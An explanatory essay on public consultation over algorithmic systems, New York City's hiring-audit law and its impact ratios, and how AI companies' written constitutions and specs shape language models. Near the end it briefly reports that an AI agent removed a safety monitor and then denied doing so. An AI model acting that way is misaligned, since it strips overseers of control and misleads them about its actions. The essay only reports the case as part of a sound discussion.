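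### The legibility trap

In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) try to explain why the problem persists despite so much criticism. They borrow the idea of legibility from the political scientist James Scott, who described how states simplify social life into standard categories that officials can administer. An agency has to show that it consulted people, so it records meetings, attendance and comments in categories that it chose in advance. These categories can accommodate a request to remove a variable but not a demand that the agency not build the system. Pandey and Saxena call this the legibility trap. They think it catches well-meaning officials too, and that better record-keeping can make it worse.

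The study's evidence comes from 22 documents about three systems: Allegheny's tool, facial recognition by Detroit's police, and rules on police surveillance in Oakland, California. Its method is critical discourse analysis, which treats the wording of a text as evidence about power. For each document, the two authors asked how community voices appeared, what words described people's contributions, how officials justified decisions, where the public appeared, and what people had said elsewhere that the document left out. Both coded every document and settled disagreements by discussion.

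Pandey and Saxena found that "community" in Allegheny's documents mostly meant service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and officials. Families appeared only as subjects of data. At the meetings, presenters reassured people that the tool would not collect new information, but the documents do not record anyone asking whether poverty should count as a sign of danger to a child. In Detroit, Tawana Petty told the city council that police were using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council treated her objection as one preference to weigh against crime victims' wish for better policing, and extended the contract. Petty later described being "beyond exhausted", and Pandey and Saxena argue that repeatedly inviting people to speak without giving them a real answer is itself a harm.

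Pandey and Saxena treat Oakland as a partial exception. Its city council cannot approve police surveillance technology until it has considered the advice of a civilian Privacy Advisory Commission and found that the benefits outweigh the costs. The law was in place before any particular consultation began, the commission is outside the police department, the burden of proof is on the city, and the police must report every year. Pandey and Saxena call this a "binding no", but the wording they quote requires the council only to consider the commission's advice, not to follow it. The commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents the commission had requested.

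The comparison with Oakland is the most useful part of the paper, because it identifies arrangements that another city could copy. The claim about filtering is weaker, especially for Allegheny. Pandey and Saxena say they included one community-produced document for each case, but their list for Allegheny has none. They also quote the county's account of its early sessions with "key external stakeholders" but leave out the next sentence, which mentions three open meetings. Those meetings may have achieved little, but readers should know they took place.

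The objection about poverty did reach the people who built the tool. Pandey and Saxena find it in research with affected families by Anna Brown and colleagues (2019), including Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, two of the tool's developers. The county's 2024 paper also lists the view that families should get the money instead, before dismissing the participants' concerns as a whole. An agency's documents can show how it described a meeting, but not what people said there or what officials privately concluded.

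### When people refuse the system

Refusal is a form of contestation in which people object to a system's existence instead of proposing a better version. People can refuse a system after engaging with its details, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did. The council heard three presentations and won some changes, then gave a reason for stopping that no change of variables could address, because even a fairer model would still check every applicant to find a small number of frauds. By leaving, its members also made it harder for the city to claim their approval.

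Consultation improved the model in Amsterdam, where the city dropped age and used fewer variables after listening to the council. But these changes did not prevent the bias that appeared in the pilot, and they did not address the council's main objection. In Allegheny, the evidence that consultation improved the model is weaker. The documented reasons for the largest changes are new data formats, statistical tests and the reactions of hotline staff. The county says that frontline staff also influenced its rules for using the score. Consultation changed the tool there, but the influence that is easiest to trace came from the county's own employees.

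Amsterdam is also a difficult case for the legibility trap, because nobody filtered out the council's refusal. The council put it in a letter, which the city received and reporters could read years later. But the council had no power to stop the project, and the elected politicians who could have debated its objection heard about the model too late. The pilot ended because of its results, though the refusal may have helped. Groot Wassink said he would have found it hard to justify a biased algorithm and expected deserved criticism, and the council had made sure that critics were ready.

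This does not mean that an advisory council should have a veto. Fifteen people cannot speak for all of Amsterdam's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients, and other residents also have an interest in how the city spends welfare money. Refusing a model also leaves the existing process in place. Amsterdam's caseworkers still wrongly flagged some groups more than others after Smart Check ended, and Allegheny's staff had dismissed one in four of the reports that the model would have rated most serious. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered the old system discriminatory too. She wanted the city to deal with low benefits, burdensome paperwork and its distrust of applicants.

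## New York City's hiring law, which requires a measure but sets no limit

Amsterdam's officials chose to test their welfare model for bias, whereas New York City requires a similar test from employers who use certain software to select job applicants. Under Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021, these employers must hire an independent auditor every year and publish how often the software favours people of each sex and race. But the law sets no limit on the difference between groups. If the software picks one group three times as often as another, the employer can publish that figure and keep using the software, unless another law forbids it.

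### Which hiring software the law covers

The council left the details to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) covers software that uses a statistical model to score, rank or classify candidates, but only if the employer relies on the result alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other evidence. For example, the law applies if a manager gives a software score a weight of 40% and an interview and a work sample 30% each. If she lowers the score's weight to 35% and raises the interview's to 35%, the law no longer applies, though no applicant could tell that the weights had changed.

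The law also covers a model only if a computer chose at least some of its inputs or weights. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, note that this leaves out models with weights set by hand, even if those weights are deliberately discriminatory. Weights set by hand are also the easiest for an outsider to read and dispute.

Employers must post a summary of the latest audit on their website and tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, if one is available. DCWP's rule expressly does not require employers to offer one, although DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this provision as a right to "opt out". Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

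### The impact ratio and the four-fifths guideline

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose the software picks 60 of 200 men and 36 of 150 women for interview. The men's selection rate is 30% and the women's is 24%, so the women's impact ratio is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.80. If the software gives scores instead of picking people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Auditors calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of these, such as Asian women.

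Federal agencies had long used the same arithmetic under the four-fifths guideline. It generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as "evidence of adverse impact" (quoted in Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025), so employers know when to expect questions. Adverse impact, also called disparate impact, means that a selection method disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. If the software had picked one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.78, which is under the threshold. That would not prove illegal discrimination, because the employer could try to justify its method. A method with a ratio above 0.8 can also be illegal.

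New York City requires employers to publish a ratio but sets no minimum for it. DCWP's rule includes an example in which an employer scores applicants for "culture fit". Three of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, which gives the women a ratio of 0.33. The employer must publish this number, but the rule attaches no other consequence to it. The audit does not cover what "culture fit" means or why it should matter. Job applicants can see only how the software treated large groups of people, not its target, weights or threshold, whereas kidney patients could read the formula that ranked them.

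Small groups make the ratios unstable. In the rule's other example, a tool that screens CVs, only Native American women fall below 0.8. The tool selected seven of the 17, for a ratio of 0.79, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor could leave out this group's ratio because the group makes up less than 2% of applicants. The example also contains a mistake that readers could not notice without the numbers behind the ratios. One table gives Hispanic applicants a ratio of 0.97, but the numbers in a second table, which splits them by sex, give 0.84.

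The median can hide a large gap too. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 are men, the women's ratio for interviews is 4 ÷ 16, or 0.25. In a January 2023 comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the auditing firm Holistic AI warned of a related problem, that scores bunched at two extremes could also make the measure misleading.

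### Measures of fairness that conflict

The impact ratio compares how often the software selects people from each group, without regard to how well anyone would do the job. The bail example involved two other aims, calibration (equally reliable predictions for every group) and equal error rates, which conflict when the outcome is more common in one group. In the invented hiring example below, 50 of the 100 applicants in Group A and 35 of the 100 in Group B would do the job well, perhaps because fewer people in Group B could afford training. The last two columns show two ways of treating Group B.

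| | Group A | Group B, equally reliable | Group B, equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 50 | 25 | 41 |
| Recommended applicants who would do well | 40 of 50 (80%) | 20 of 25 (80%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |
| Rejected applicants who would do well | 10 of 50 (20%) | 15 of 75 (20%) | 7 of 59 (12%) |
| Strong applicants whom the tool rejects | 10 of 50 (20%) | 15 of 35 (43%) | 7 of 35 (20%) |
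| Weak applicants whom the tool recommends | 10 of 50 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) | 13 of 65 (20%) |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

The equally reliable version rejects strong applicants from Group B more than twice as often as those from Group A, while equal error rates make a recommendation less trustworthy for Group B. A better tool could shrink these gaps, but only a perfect one could close them all. Alexandra Chouldechova proved this for yes-or-no predictions in a 2017 paper. Let *p* be the share of a group who would do well, *m* the share of strong applicants whom the tool misses, and *v* the share of its recommendations that are right. The tool correctly recommends *p*(1 − *m*) of the group. These people are a fraction *v* of everyone it recommends, so its wrong recommendations come to *p*(1 − *m*)(1 − *v*) ÷ *v*. Dividing by the share of weak applicants, 1 − *p*, gives

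share of weak applicants recommended = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

If two groups have the same *v* and *m* but a different *p*, the result must differ between them, unless the tool's recommendations are always right or it misses every strong applicant.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in a paper also published in 2017. If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals *p*, the share of its applicants who are strong. If its strong applicants average *x* and its weak applicants average *y*, then *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*. When *x* and *y* are the same in two groups with different values of *p*, the only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which means perfect prediction.

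People can reasonably disagree about which measure to prefer. An employer may care most about reliable recommendations, while a strong applicant from Group B would want equal error rates. Someone who thinks the gap in training is unjust may want an impact ratio of 1. That would mean recommending 50 people from Group B, which would satisfy neither of the other two aims.

The impact ratio is practical because an auditor can calculate it without knowing how rejected applicants would have performed. Because it doesn't measure performance, it cannot show whether a low figure comes from a faulty tool or from unequal opportunities earlier in life. A legal minimum of 0.8 would have ruled out the middle version in the table and allowed the last one, but the city set no minimum and so avoided choosing between them.

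### How the rules became narrower

DCWP published draft rules in September and December 2022, held a hearing on each draft, and published the final version in April 2023. City & State's *NYC's law to prevent artificial intelligence bias in hiring is in limbo* (2023) reported that some companies and business groups wanted a narrow definition of the tools. Civil rights and privacy advocates warned that this would create loopholes. Several speakers at the January hearing said the draft would exempt many tools, because employers rarely let software replace human judgement entirely. Council member Selvena Brooks-Powers said the wording could make the law less effective against racial bias.

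The final version broadened the technical definition of a model but kept the demanding test of how much an employer relies on it. Groves and colleagues, who interviewed 17 people working with the law, conclude that industry lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. The audit also does not cover age or disability. Axios' *NYC law promises to regulate AI in hiring, but leaves crucial gaps* (2023) quoted the critic Scherer, who said bias could enter an assessment "from a million different angles" and that a single statistical test would not find it.

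Employers did not get everything they asked for. NYU Langone Health requested an exemption for hospitals, saying that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in a year and that ten days' notice would delay urgent hiring. The final rule kept the ten days. Another commenter, Tim, argued that the city was focusing on the wrong part of hiring, because a recruiter who rejects a CV after ten seconds leaves no record that anyone could audit. This is a fair objection to the law's scope, since an applicant who avoids the software has no published figures on the bias of the person who reads the CV instead.

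The 19 online comments on the second draft came largely from software vendors, auditing firms, employers' groups, lawyers and academics. The kidney committee had heard from patients who expected to lose under its proposal and could see that forecast in a chart. Job applicants in New York had no such forecast, and many could not have known which employers would later score them.

### What employers published

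*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 for evidence of compliance. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer and often gave up after clicking through more than a dozen pages.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer may use no such software, may have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or may have hidden the report on an obscure page of its website. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". When the team wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company said it had stopped using the software for jobs in New York.

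Almost all the ratios in the published reports were above 0.8, but employers had a reason to publish only good results. A low ratio could help someone sue them, and the fine for not publishing might cost less than a lawsuit. Auditors told Groves's team that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below the four-fifths line, and that some clients had paid for an audit but kept it private. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. The employer may have stopped using the tool, but it did not answer the researchers' questions.

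Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, which took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. A full audit can contain more than 20 ratios, and one low ratio for a small group is enough to put it in that 53%, so this result conflicts less with the earlier one than it seems to.

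Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the sex or race of some applicants, and the auditor left those people out. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the women's ratio is 0.90, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 45 of 150 and their ratio 0.60. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could test might be below 0.8. The true share is probably much smaller, since the excluded applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%.

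Some audits contained hardly any information about hiring. The rule allows "test data" when an employer has too few real cases, and one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Employers can also pool their data with other companies that use the same tool, so readers often can't tell how much of an audit reflects the employer that published it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rule leaves open whether auditors should test the software alone or the whole hiring process around it.

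### Complaints and the state's audit of the city

None of these studies describes a complaint, lawsuit or public campaign that resulted from a published ratio. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints to DCWP when they published their study, and a year later Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action. The closest thing to a challenge was the researchers' own public criticism of the reports they had collected.

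An applicant who learns that a tool selects her group half as often as another has nothing to report under this law, because the employer has complied with it. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* invites people to report an employer that used a tool without the required audit. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, people must take complaints of discrimination to the city's human rights commission.

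In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, found the city's enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Both write for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

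DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. But such evidence is very hard to obtain under the law, since an employer that publishes nothing may not be required to publish anything. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and more use of the city's technical experts. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Wright and colleagues had thought that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The state's auditors concluded that it did have this power and rarely used it.

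Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. A stricter department could get many more employers to publish their ratios, but it could not use this law to make them improve those ratios.

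### Federal law as the missing limit

The city could leave out a limit partly because federal law already seemed to set one. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination at work, and since 1991 it has expressly covered practices with a disparate impact that the employer cannot justify. A published ratio of 0.5 could have alerted the federal agency that enforces Title VII.

That support has weakened since April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. A federal memo in June 2026 went further and argued that such enforcement contradicts Title VII, according to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026). Neither the order nor the memo can repeal a statute, and workers can still bring their own lawsuits. One of the best known, *Mobley v. Workday*, is testing whether a company that sells hiring software can be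 liable for discrimination (Mills, 2026). Derek Mobley filed it in February 2023, before the city began enforcing its audit requirement, so it did not start with a published ratio.

If the federal government stays out of these cases, employers have less to fear from publishing a low ratio and less reason to fix the software.

Some states are setting their own limits. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, explain that since January 2026 Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for membership of such a group. This is almost the opposite of New York's approach, because Illinois prohibits the harmful result but doesn't make employers publish a yearly measurement of it. Applicants in Illinois therefore have a clearer right than those in New York, but they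 may struggle to find the evidence they need to use it. New York's law may provide applicants with a figure, but the law gives them no right to act on it.

### Disclosure in the European Union and Canada

The European Union's AI Act requires a broader account of possible harm than New York's law does. Under Article 27, certain organisations must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk AI system. They must describe whom the system will affect, what harm it could do, how people will supervise it and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how those affected can complain. They then report the results to a regulator, and public authorities must also enter a summary in an EU database.

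The Act treats hiring software as high-risk, but the duty in Article 27 mainly binds public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Most private employers are exempt. Like the New York law, Article 27 sets no level of harm at which an organisation must abandon a system, although other parts of the Act impose requirements on high-risk systems and give people a right to an explanation of some decisions. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, possibly until December 2027.

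Canada's federal government publishes a register of the AI systems its departments use. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that describes the register as offering visibility without contestability, meaning that people can look up a system but can't use the register to challenge what it does. A separate Canadian directive requires departments to tell people how to contest certain automated decisions, so the register gives an incomplete picture of their rights.

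Gaikwad and colleagues propose four questions for any such rule: who is affected, what harm the government tracks, where a person can complain, and who has authority to correct the problem. New York's law specifies the first two for sex and race. It lets people complain only when an employer has failed to publish an audit or give notice, and it gives nobody the authority to correct a biased tool. Gaikwad and colleagues also show that duties to inform people can be fragile. In 2024 the US government told its agencies to notify people about certain uses of AI and let them opt out. In April 2025 it dropped both requirements but kept the duty to compile inventories.

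### The case for requiring a measure first

Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist who commented on the draft rules, thinks the law has loopholes but is much better than nothing. In NYU Tandon's *New York City moves to regulate how AI is used in hiring*, she argues that "until you try to regulate, you won't learn how". If the council had needed to agree on a minimum ratio in 2021, it might have passed no law, or it might have copied the four-fifths line, which critics regard as an arbitrary compromise, according to Groves and colleagues. Employers could then have complied by reaching a ratio of 0.8 at the median while interviewing only the top scorers.

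Procedural rules can produce evidence while people argue about the substance, and in some respects this law did. Before 2023 nobody could have compared 116 audits of commercial hiring tools. The comparison revealed faults that few people would have predicted, including invented applicants, ratios above 1 and new reports that overwrote old ones at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues used it to make ten recommendations, including a central archive, a standard format and a version number for every tool. DCWP reviewed companies from lists that researchers had compiled, and the state's auditors then reviewed the same companies again.

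But employers decide whether the law covers them and have reasons to hide bad results, so the published ratios do not show how biased hiring software is in general or whether it is improving. A debate about limits needs that evidence most. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination. A better version would require every employer that scores applicants to report to the city, including those that say the score has little influence. It would also set a deadline for the council to consider a limit.

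New York's experience has not necessarily led other lawmakers to require more measurement. Connecticut's new law, which applies from October 2027, borrows from New York's framework but does not require bias audits. Employers will have to tell applicants that they use a tool, what it is for and what data it analyses. If someone sues for discrimination, the court may consider whether the employer tested the tool for bias.

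## Public input into the written rules of language models

New York's hiring law makes employers publish a measurement but not the rule behind it. The companies that build large language models, the systems inside chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, instead publish long prose documents about how a model should behave, with almost no numbers. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec, short for specification. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) explained that people should be able to "understand and discuss the practical choices involved in shaping model behavior".

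Abebe and colleagues hoped for much the same from formal models but assumed that someone must state a computer's objective. A language model learns most of its objective from examples, and the published rules are only one influence on it.

### From a sentence to a model's behaviour

Anthropic's original method, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues named Constitutional AI in 2022, turns text into behaviour roughly as follows.

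1. Text: the company writes each principle as an instruction for comparing answers, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful".
2. Example judgements: a language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a model picks the one that fits a principle better. This happens many thousands of times.
3. Learned reward: a fitting procedure uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a number.
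4. Behaviour: further training adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn higher rewards.

Before the comparisons begin, the model also criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles. In an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people make the comparisons.

Reward models often rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, where *r* is the reward for an answer:

chance that answer A beats answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

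Equal rewards give A a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 gives it 73%. The last step then typically maximises this quantity:

objective = average reward − β × distance from the earlier model

Engineers choose β, which stops the chatbot from drifting into strange answers that score well. Neither β nor the rewards appear in the constitution.

Repeating a principle in the text can give it more weight. In an invented example, a user asks whether her poem is any good. Answer A is frank about its faults, and answer B is warm and vague. The constitution has three principles, on honesty, kindness and politeness, and the program draws one at random for each comparison. The honesty principle always favours A and the other two always favour B, so A wins a third of the time and its reward is 0.69 below B's. The drafters then add two sentences restating the honesty principle, without meaning to change anything.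 Three of the five principles now favour A, so it wins 60% of the time and its reward is 0.41 above B's.

OpenAI does not tie its Model Spec to one training method. In 2024, people producing RLHF data used it as a guideline, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's "Model Spec" aims to guide AI behavior*. OpenAI also uses deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written rules before it answers. Anthropic now uses its constitution to create training material as well as to rank answers (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*).

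### Choices made during training

Much of what shapes a model's behaviour is not in the published text. How the judging model interprets "respectful" depends on what it learned earlier. Engineers choose the prompts, and a principle about disabled users will have little effect if few prompts involve them. Companies also add instructions, such as the supplementary guidelines Anthropic gives Claude on medical advice, cybersecurity and attempts to trick it, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*.

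In its Model Spec, OpenAI settles some conflicts between rules openly, through a "chain of command" that gives every rule and instruction a level of authority. A user who asks for a comic insult can get one, because the request outranks a low-level default against abuse, but no user's request can override the rule against helping to build a bomb. This ranking is probably the most formal part of the Spec. Elsewhere, OpenAI lists considerations and leaves the balance to judgement. For example, a model working on someone's computer should avoid irreversible actions and finish the task quickly, but OpenAI gives no figure for how much delay is acceptable to avoid a mistake.

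A readable document differs from an objective function, which gives every option a number, so that two people with the same formula and data must arrive at the same ranking. In the household-subsidy example, anyone with a calculator could quadruple the weight on one family's ruin and see which households moved up the ranking. If a company replaces "most respectful" with "most honest" in a chatbot's written rules, it has to retrain the model to see how the answers change, because nobody can calculate them from the text. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation".

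Learned objectives therefore weaken the first premise of Abebe and colleagues' argument, that a computer forces somebody to make a vague aim precise, because language models can act on vague aims. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and test constitutions, describes earlier research in which a few general principles about the good of humanity produced a relatively harmless assistant, though specific principles gave finer control. A company can leave an aim vague and let training fill in the rest, so it chooses whether to write and publish detailed rules.

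### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, tested whether members of the public could supply a language model's principles (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the survey company did not track. They also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, after a pilot without this filter produced poor data.

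Participants used a version of Polis, a website on which people vote on one another's short statements. They could agree, disagree or pass, and had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them drawn from Anthropic's constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, insults and nonsense, which left 275 statements.

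They also removed proposals that could not be carried out through training. One was "The AI should report illegal activity", which would need a reporting system outside the model, but the exercise covered only the model's answers.

To choose among the rest, the team used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other, and each statement got a score:

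consensus = share of the first group that agrees × share of the second group that agrees

If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree, the score is 0.475, although almost four-fifths of all participants like the statement. If 86% of each group agree, the score is 0.74. The effective cutoff was 0.723, so every statement that passed had the support of at least 72% of each group. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that such a process is a kind of majority rule. The formula partly addresses this objection because it prevented the larger group from simply outvoting the smaller one, but it did not protect a minority scattered across both groups.

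Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They merged similar statements, because repetition would have given an idea extra influence, and reworded each one as an instruction. Anthropic's text is more repetitive and uses the word "harmless" six times.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution and Anthropic's overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. Most of its principles seemed to be the participants' own, whereas Anthropic had borrowed from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

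The team then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias test | Less bias in all nine categories | More bias in all nine categories |

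The two rating rows use Elo scores, the system used to rate chess players. On the usual scale, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons, so few users would notice the difference. It is unclear which model did better, because Huang and colleagues call the measure "harmlessness" in their text and "harmfulness" in their table.

The fall in bias was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's principle on that subject. Neither model leaned further left or right than the other, but the public model's answers matched the opinions of every American political group slightly less well, by two or three percentage points, even though Americans had written its rules. The researchers think the public model declined political questions more often because participants had asked for impartiality. The participants might well have approved of the result, since people can want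 an impartial chatbot without wanting it to share their politics.

Users would notice the difference in some answers. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. But two of the researchers had written prompts specifically to bring out such differences, and the team had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. The team also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Participants could vote for both honesty and kindness, but they couldn't say how the model should choose between them in a case like that of the woman with the poem.

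In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from this work, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

### OpenAI's survey in 19 countries

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people to judge answers rather than write rules. The participants lived in 19 countries, with around a third in the United States, and all could read English. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking.

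A reasoning model called the Model Spec Ranker ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with its ranking about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement between pairs of answers, chance would give 50%, and 80% would mean disagreeing on roughly one of the six pairs in each set. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

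The 80% is weaker evidence of public support for the Spec than it looks. Participants never read the Spec, and the figure compares their choices with one model's interpretation of it. OpenAI had already trained that model on data about human preferences, so it might agree with people for reasons largely unrelated to the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges this and calls the Spec "inherently underspecified".

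Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and checked whether the ranker then agreed with people more often. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against participants' explanations. The researcher inferred that people would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals to check whether it had understood their views.

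OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted a clarification on political content, refused a change on tailored political content and deferred one on erotica, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). OpenAI explains that participants had judged individual answers without weighing wider risks, such as mass political manipulation or harm to children.

Those risks are real, and a user who likes one persuasive message may not have considered the effect of a million such messages. But OpenAI designed the study around individual answers, which gave it a reason to discount the answers that challenged the company most. It could have described the risks and asked people to weigh them, and it says future work should allow more context and time for deliberation.

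### The documents in 2026

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its short list of principles with a constitution of 79 pages, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors and thanks outside reviewers. The web version calls the text "the final authority" on the company's vision for Claude. The constitution covers Anthropic's main public models but does not fully fit some specialised ones.

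OpenAI reorganised its Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It updated the chain of command and dropped most of its style rules. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that Microsoft had published its own rulebook in September.

Both companies admit that their models depart from the text. OpenAI explained in March that training can lag behind a new version or accidentally teach the opposite of a rule, and that it can never cover every situation. It added that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations. In October OpenAI again wrote that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. According to Constantin, OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that one of its agents removed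 a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

Evidence on how well models follow their written rules comes mainly from the companies that make them. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) included the first results for its models. In March 2026 the company released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each. OpenAI says newer models comply better in all areas, though a small part of the improvement comes from judging old models by recent rules. Anthropic promises to report departures from its constitution in the technical documents that accompany its models.

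OpenAI wrote the rules and the test, and reported the results itself. Because it published the test, outsiders can at least examine and criticize the scenarios. But the test has only a few examples per rule, so it will miss many of the unusual cases in which a model is most likely to go wrong.

### Whether prose is precise enough to dispute

Published rules give critics specific text to dispute. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that people can understand and debate a list of principles much more easily than the private choices of thousands of paid raters. OpenAI says a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". In one example from its Spec, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The Spec treats writing the plan as correct and lecturing the user on ethics as a violation. An anti-smoking campaigner could object to that example without knowing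 anything about reward models.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the October revision with the previous version change by change, which he could do only because both texts were public. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he concludes that the new version is similar in substance, but that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so do not show a reader or a model what to do in hard cases.

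His complaint bears on the main objection to prose, which is that it brings back the vagueness formalising was supposed to remove. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that the model "should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum", and accepts that people could read it in many ways. Anthropic's text firmly prohibits some things, including help with weapons capable of mass casualties. Dorf on Law's *What SCOTUS Could Learn From the New Constitution for Claude* (2026) compares these prohibitions with the fixed age limits in the US Constitution, which rarely cause disputes. Most of the interesting arguments are about the open-ended clauses.

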